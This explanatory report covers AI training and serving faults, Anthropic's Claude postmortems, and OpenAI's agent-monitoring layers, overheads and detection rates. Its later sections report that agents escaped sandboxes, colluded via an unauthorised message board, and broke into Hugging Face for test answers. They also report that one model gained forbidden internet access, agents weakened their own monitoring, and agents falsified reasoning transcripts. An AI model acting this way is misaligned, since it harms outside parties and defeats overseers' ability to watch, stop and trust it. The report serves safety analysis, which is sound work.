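The two measures ranked the parts differently. Most faults in the forward pass caused a visible jump in the loss that later steps largely corrected. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers a model compares to determine which earlier words matter for the current one, caused only modest jumps but the largest lasting damage. An alarm triggered by jumps in the loss would therefore often miss the faults that do lasting damage, while going off for ones that later steps largely correct. Similarly, a company that monitors its invoice agent by counting error messages would miss a mistaken belief about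 a supplier, because it produces no error message.

Xia and colleagues protect each part in a way that suits its faults:

- They calculate the queries and keys twice and compare a 128-bit fingerprint of each result.
- For the rest of the forward pass, they measure how much each step enlarges the numbers passing through it, and compare each chip with the median of the others. They leave a chip out of its own reference value so that it can't hide its own fault.
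- In the backward pass, they rescale the numbers so that a flipped bit does less harm.

The rescaling works because computers store these numbers with an exponent, as in scientific notation. Flipping bit *j* of the exponent multiplies the number by 2^(2^*j*) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. For *j* = 3, that factor is 256. An adjustment that is 256 times too small adds almost nothing to the total, but one that is 256 times too large can distort the whole update. Multiplying all the adjustments by a suitable power of two beforehand turns more of the important bits into 1s, so a flip is more likely to shrink a number than to inflate it.

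On two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, these protections kept training close to a fault-free run and added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time, compared with roughly 100% for running everything twice.

The result depends on the kind of fault. Xia and colleagues assume that each error is transient, so a second calculation on the same chip will probably be correct. But *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* attributes most of the corruption seen in large training runs to latent defects that appear under certain conditions. If the same conditions produce the same error twice, the fingerprints match, as the two errors did on Google's encrypting core. Comparing results with other chips avoids this problem but tends to miss faults in the queries and keys.

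*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) tests a simpler remedy, which is to repeat the latest training step when an update to the weights looks suspicious. This limited the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating only suspicious steps saves compute, but it misses faults that don't produce a suspicious update. If the chip's defect is permanent, the step may also have to be repeated on a different chip.

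Another design, SpareTrain, duplicates the whole computation but uses time when the chips would otherwise be idle, according to Xia and colleagues. Relying on idle time for checks is more reasonable in training than for an agent that pays invoices. Idle periods recur throughout a training run, and a bad update caught late can still be undone by restoring an earlier copy of the weights, whereas a payment can't be undone this way.

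A deployed model's weights don't change, so a brief chip error usually affects one reply or one conversation. The damage is smaller than during training but harder to trace, because the only sign of the error may be a wrong amount in a payment call.

### Three faults that degraded Claude

A model running on healthy chips can also give bad answers if the software that serves it is faulty. Anthropic described such a case in unusual detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August, and the company opened an investigation late that month. It found three unrelated faults that overlapped in time.

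The earliest problem began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests for the model. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

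Agents are especially exposed to these faults because they make many calls. If an invoice takes ten calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the fault affects 7.7% of invoices. If the chance is 16%, it affects 83%. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. The fault would then affect fewer invoices, but most of the calls for each one.

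On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip began to give high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the serving software picks one. Parts of this calculation ran at different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug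 in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens.

The bug produced completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. Its appearance also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, so a single known-answer test could easily pass on a faulty server. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

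### Why the existing tests missed them

Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to a small group of users first. It says these checks did not expose the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its score may hardly change. It also says that the evaluations were noisy, that each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and that privacy controls kept engineers from reading the conversations that had gone wrong.

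Noise in benchmark scores can hide a fault that affects few requests. As a rough example, suppose a healthy model answers 85% of benchmark questions correctly, and each test draws 1,000 new questions. Chance alone then typically moves the score by about 1.1 percentage points. If requests sent to the wrong servers score 20 points lower, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the average by only 0.16 points. The company would need around 200,000 questions to distinguish that drop from chance. Misrouting 16% of requests would lower the average by 3.2 points, which 1,000 questions would probably be enough to detect.

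Sending test questions to each group of servers separately is far more efficient. A 20-point drop on the affected servers would stand out after about 100 questions. Being able to tell which path each question took therefore matters more than how many questions a company asks.

The test questions also have to go through the same router as customers' requests. A benchmark sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect that those requests are going elsewhere. For this reason, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised to develop evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it added a test for unexpected characters. The character test is specific and takes little compute, but it is of little use against a fault that produces fluent, plausible and slightly worse English.

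The invoice agent's two test invoices in every 60 should arrive by e-mail and go through the ordinary harness, account and servers. A company that rents its model can't choose the server, but it can record the time, the model version and any server label returned with each reply. If test invoices start to fail, those records may show what the failures have in common.

### A later fault, in the harness

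Claude's answers worsened again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products. The model and the servers were working properly, which Anthropic says it could confirm immediately, so a check on the servers could not have found the causes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long delays could make the program look frozen. Users preferred better answers, so it restored the old default on 7 April. On 16 April, it told the model to keep its text between tool calls to at most 25 words and its final replies to at most 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

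The most instructive fault for people who run agents came from an attempt to save computing in Claude Code. When a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted older reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but gradually lost its record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

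An invoice agent could easily run into the same bug. Payments that wait more than an hour are likely to be the ones the harness has held for a clerk. When the clerk answers, the agent would resume without its reasons for suspicion, so the bug would mainly affect the payments that need the most care. Test invoices that go through without a pause would never trigger it.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug was hard to reproduce inside the company because of two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed it in most sessions. Staff were therefore testing a slightly different version from the one customers had. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, and will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the product's standing instructions.

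Anthropic also had two of its models review the faulty code afterwards. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. A single bug is little evidence about the models in general, but the result fits the finding that a checker needs the right records as well as enough ability.

Users noticed both episodes before the company's tests detected them. OpenAI has tried to make user reactions easier to use as a signal. Its alignment research blog describes having reasoning models read real conversations for signs that a model did not help, including subtle reactions from users who hadn't realised anything was wrong. This may find failures that nobody thought to test for, but only if somebody reacts. An agent that pays invoices overnight has no user in the conversation, and a supplier who receives the same payment twice may not complain.

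### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

In 2026, OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring of AI agents inside the company. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and early evidence suggested that its coming model Astra might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

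OpenAI's new monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as the company's Sol use tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that it adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that 20% is OpenAI's own estimate and that the overhead differs considerably between tasks.

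The reported figure is a share of the monitored work, not of all OpenAI's computing. If monitored work made up 30% of that computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total. The reported figure is still one of the few published overheads for monitoring agents at a large company. It is close to what the invoice agent's checks need on a bad day, but this is partly a coincidence because the invoice budget uses assumed rates.

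According to Liu, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding suspicious activity. The total delay can be longer because the 30 minutes don't include the time the system takes to find the activity. Half an hour may be soon enough for a training run that will last weeks, but it would be too slow for an instant payment.

### Layers and detection rates

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the system as five successive layers: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. This is a longer version of the two-stage check described earlier. The reviewing model also receives a random 5% of unflagged activity.

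The random sample can show OpenAI what the probes are missing, because without it the later layers would receive only the runs that the probes flag. The sample catches few incidents itself. If the probes flag 90% of bad runs and the reviewer recognises 80% of the bad runs it reads, the flagged runs give a detection rate of 72%. The sample includes 5% of the 10% of bad runs that the probes miss, so it adds 5% × 10% × 80%, or 0.4 percentage points.

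OpenAI also tested reviewing models on recordings of past incidents. According to the news site Gigazine's summary of the October publication, the three models detected 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6% of the incidents. Some of the difference may come from how OpenAI tuned its prompts, since a reviewer's instructions also affect its performance. With a spread this large, a company can't tell from its overhead alone how well its reviewer detects incidents.

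Even at the best of these rates, the reviewer missed about one recorded incident in five, which would count as only low diagnostic coverage under ISO 26262.

The recorded incidents include only those that somebody or something noticed. If the unnoticed ones are harder to recognise, the reviewer's true detection rate is lower than 79.6%. The true rate could instead be higher if OpenAI kept recordings mainly of cases that an earlier monitor had missed.

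### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious failure in OpenAI's published accounts happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. The failure had little to do with detection rates.

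Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that around 700 took part in the attack. The agents looked independent because their sandboxes were separate, but they could share what each had found. A risk assessment that treated the 1,200 runs as separate chances of a small failure would have missed this sharing.

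OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that the evaluation ran with some safeguards switched off. The company was also not monitoring the models' written reasoning during the evaluation. When OpenAI later replayed the breach, it concluded that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that monitoring was therefore absent in July, rather than tested and found inadequate.

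This is a gap in coverage, and a better monitor would not have closed it. The chance of stopping a bad run is roughly

P(stopped) = P(monitor is running) × P(it detects the run) × P(someone stops the run in time)

where each probability assumes that the previous condition holds. If the first is zero, the others don't matter.

A high average can hide such a gap. OpenAI had said earlier in 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Suppose a company leaves 0.1% of its runs unmonitored, and each of these is 1,000 times as likely to go badly wrong as an ordinary run, perhaps because it is an unusual experiment with safeguards off. About half of all serious incidents will then occur in the unmonitored runs. Companies should therefore measure coverage by risk as well as by volume. For an invoice agent, the equivalent might be the emergency payment route that staff use when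 the normal harness is down.

Coverage can also shrink while a system is running, as when OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring in the cases that ABC News reported.

The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI ran it when it already knew what had happened and had improved its monitoring. The breach also involved hundreds of agents, so the replay gives little indication of how well the monitoring would detect one agent acting quietly.

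An alert also doesn't guarantee a response. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. Jackson and Ford write that an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board in late May. More than a day's warning would have been ample if the security team had treated it as urgent, but the breach might still have happened if the team had read it as another curious experiment.

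### An alarm that did not stop the run

Another incident in September showed more clearly that detecting a problem does not guarantee stopping it. During training, an OpenAI model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

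The monitor raised the alarm well within OpenAI's 30-minute target, but the total time from fault to stop was 2 hours and 45 minutes, more than 90% of it after the alarm. Fixing the shutdown would have saved most of that time, while doubling the compute for monitoring might have saved a few minutes.

A shutdown mechanism, like a monitor, can develop a fault that nobody notices until they need it. Car engineers therefore test the parts that stop the engine as well as the parts that detect trouble. A company could trigger a false alarm in a weekly test run and confirm that the harness stops the agent and that the bank login stops working. The test takes almost no compute and gives the company a measured reaction time to use in its timing calculation instead of the one in the design documents.

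### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic has published figures for a different kind of check, which looks for people misusing its models. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

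This self-check runs in the same context and needs little computing. The servers still hold the calculations for the conversation in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few more tokens.

On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority, with a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, so it is important that the urgency scores let reviewers start with the worst cases.

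These rates measure agreement with another AI system, so they are not comparable to the miss rates in this report's invoice examples. If Claude and the classifier both miss a disguised harmful request, the comparison counts it as harmless. The 94% could be high partly because the two agree on the obvious cases.

Since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, according to Zhang and colleagues. A check that shares much with the model it examines can therefore still complement other monitors, much as probes complement separate classifiers.

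The result probably doesn't carry over to an agent's own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own actions too kindly in the same context where they took them, whereas Zhang and colleagues ask mainly about what a user wanted. When questioned by the harness, an invoice agent might be good at judging whether an e-mail looked like attempted fraud but bad at judging whether it had handled that e-mail correctly.

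### Failures that nobody has counted

A company can count the incidents its monitors found but not the ones they missed, which it needs to calculate the true miss rate. OpenAI's random sample of unflagged activity offers a way to estimate the number missed. If the reviewer reads 5% of that activity and recognises 79.6% of the bad runs it reads, each missed run has about a 4% chance of being found. Each one found therefore represents about 25 missed runs in total.

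Finding none would be only weak evidence that the probes had missed nothing. Even if 75 bad runs had escaped the probes, there would be about a 5% chance that the sample revealed none of them. With the weakest of the three reviewers, which recognised 20.4% of recorded incidents, the chance would be the same if nearly 300 had escaped. These figures assume that the reviewer does as well on runs the probes missed as on recorded incidents, and it may well do worse.

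Biologists use another method to estimate how many animals live in a lake or forest, and software testers have borrowed it. Two separate searches look for the same thing, and the overlap indicates how much both have missed:

estimated total = (found by search 1 × found by search 2) ÷ found by both

Suppose a company's monitor finds 60 bad payments in a month. Its accountants, working separately, find 20, including 15 that the monitor also found. The estimated total is 60 × 20 ÷ 15 = 80. Together, the two searches found 65, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

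The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If the agent also made 100 payments on forgeries that neither the monitor nor the accountants could recognise, both searches would return the same results and the estimate would still be 80, although the true total would be 180. Eckhardt and Lee's problem therefore affects the measurement too, because when some cases are hard for both searches to find, their overlap overstates the share that each one catches.

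The records may also be unreliable. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July breach. According to Henry, they relied on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and on the message board. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the changes were small, but METR could not rule out more skilful falsifications that it had missed. It also could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

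An invoice agent's harness should therefore write its logs to a place where the agent has no write access. This is an ordinary precaution in accounting, where the person who makes a payment doesn't also keep the only record of it.

Outside readers can't settle most of these questions from a company's publications, because the company chooses which incidents to describe, which recordings to test on and which overhead to report. Even a company that reports honestly may have no way of knowing what its monitors missed. A rise in reported incidents can mean either that agents are behaving worse or that monitoring has improved.

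monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about monitoring. Among these are that monitors cover every place where the company uses agents internally, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. They note that companies often build monitors from their own internal models, so the last claim requires evidence about shared faults. Their first pilot is with OpenAI.

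Coverage is probably the easiest of these claims to test. An evaluator can list every place where agents run and every place where monitors run, then compare the two lists. This could have exposed the gap in July before the evaluation started, even if no one knew how good the monitor was.
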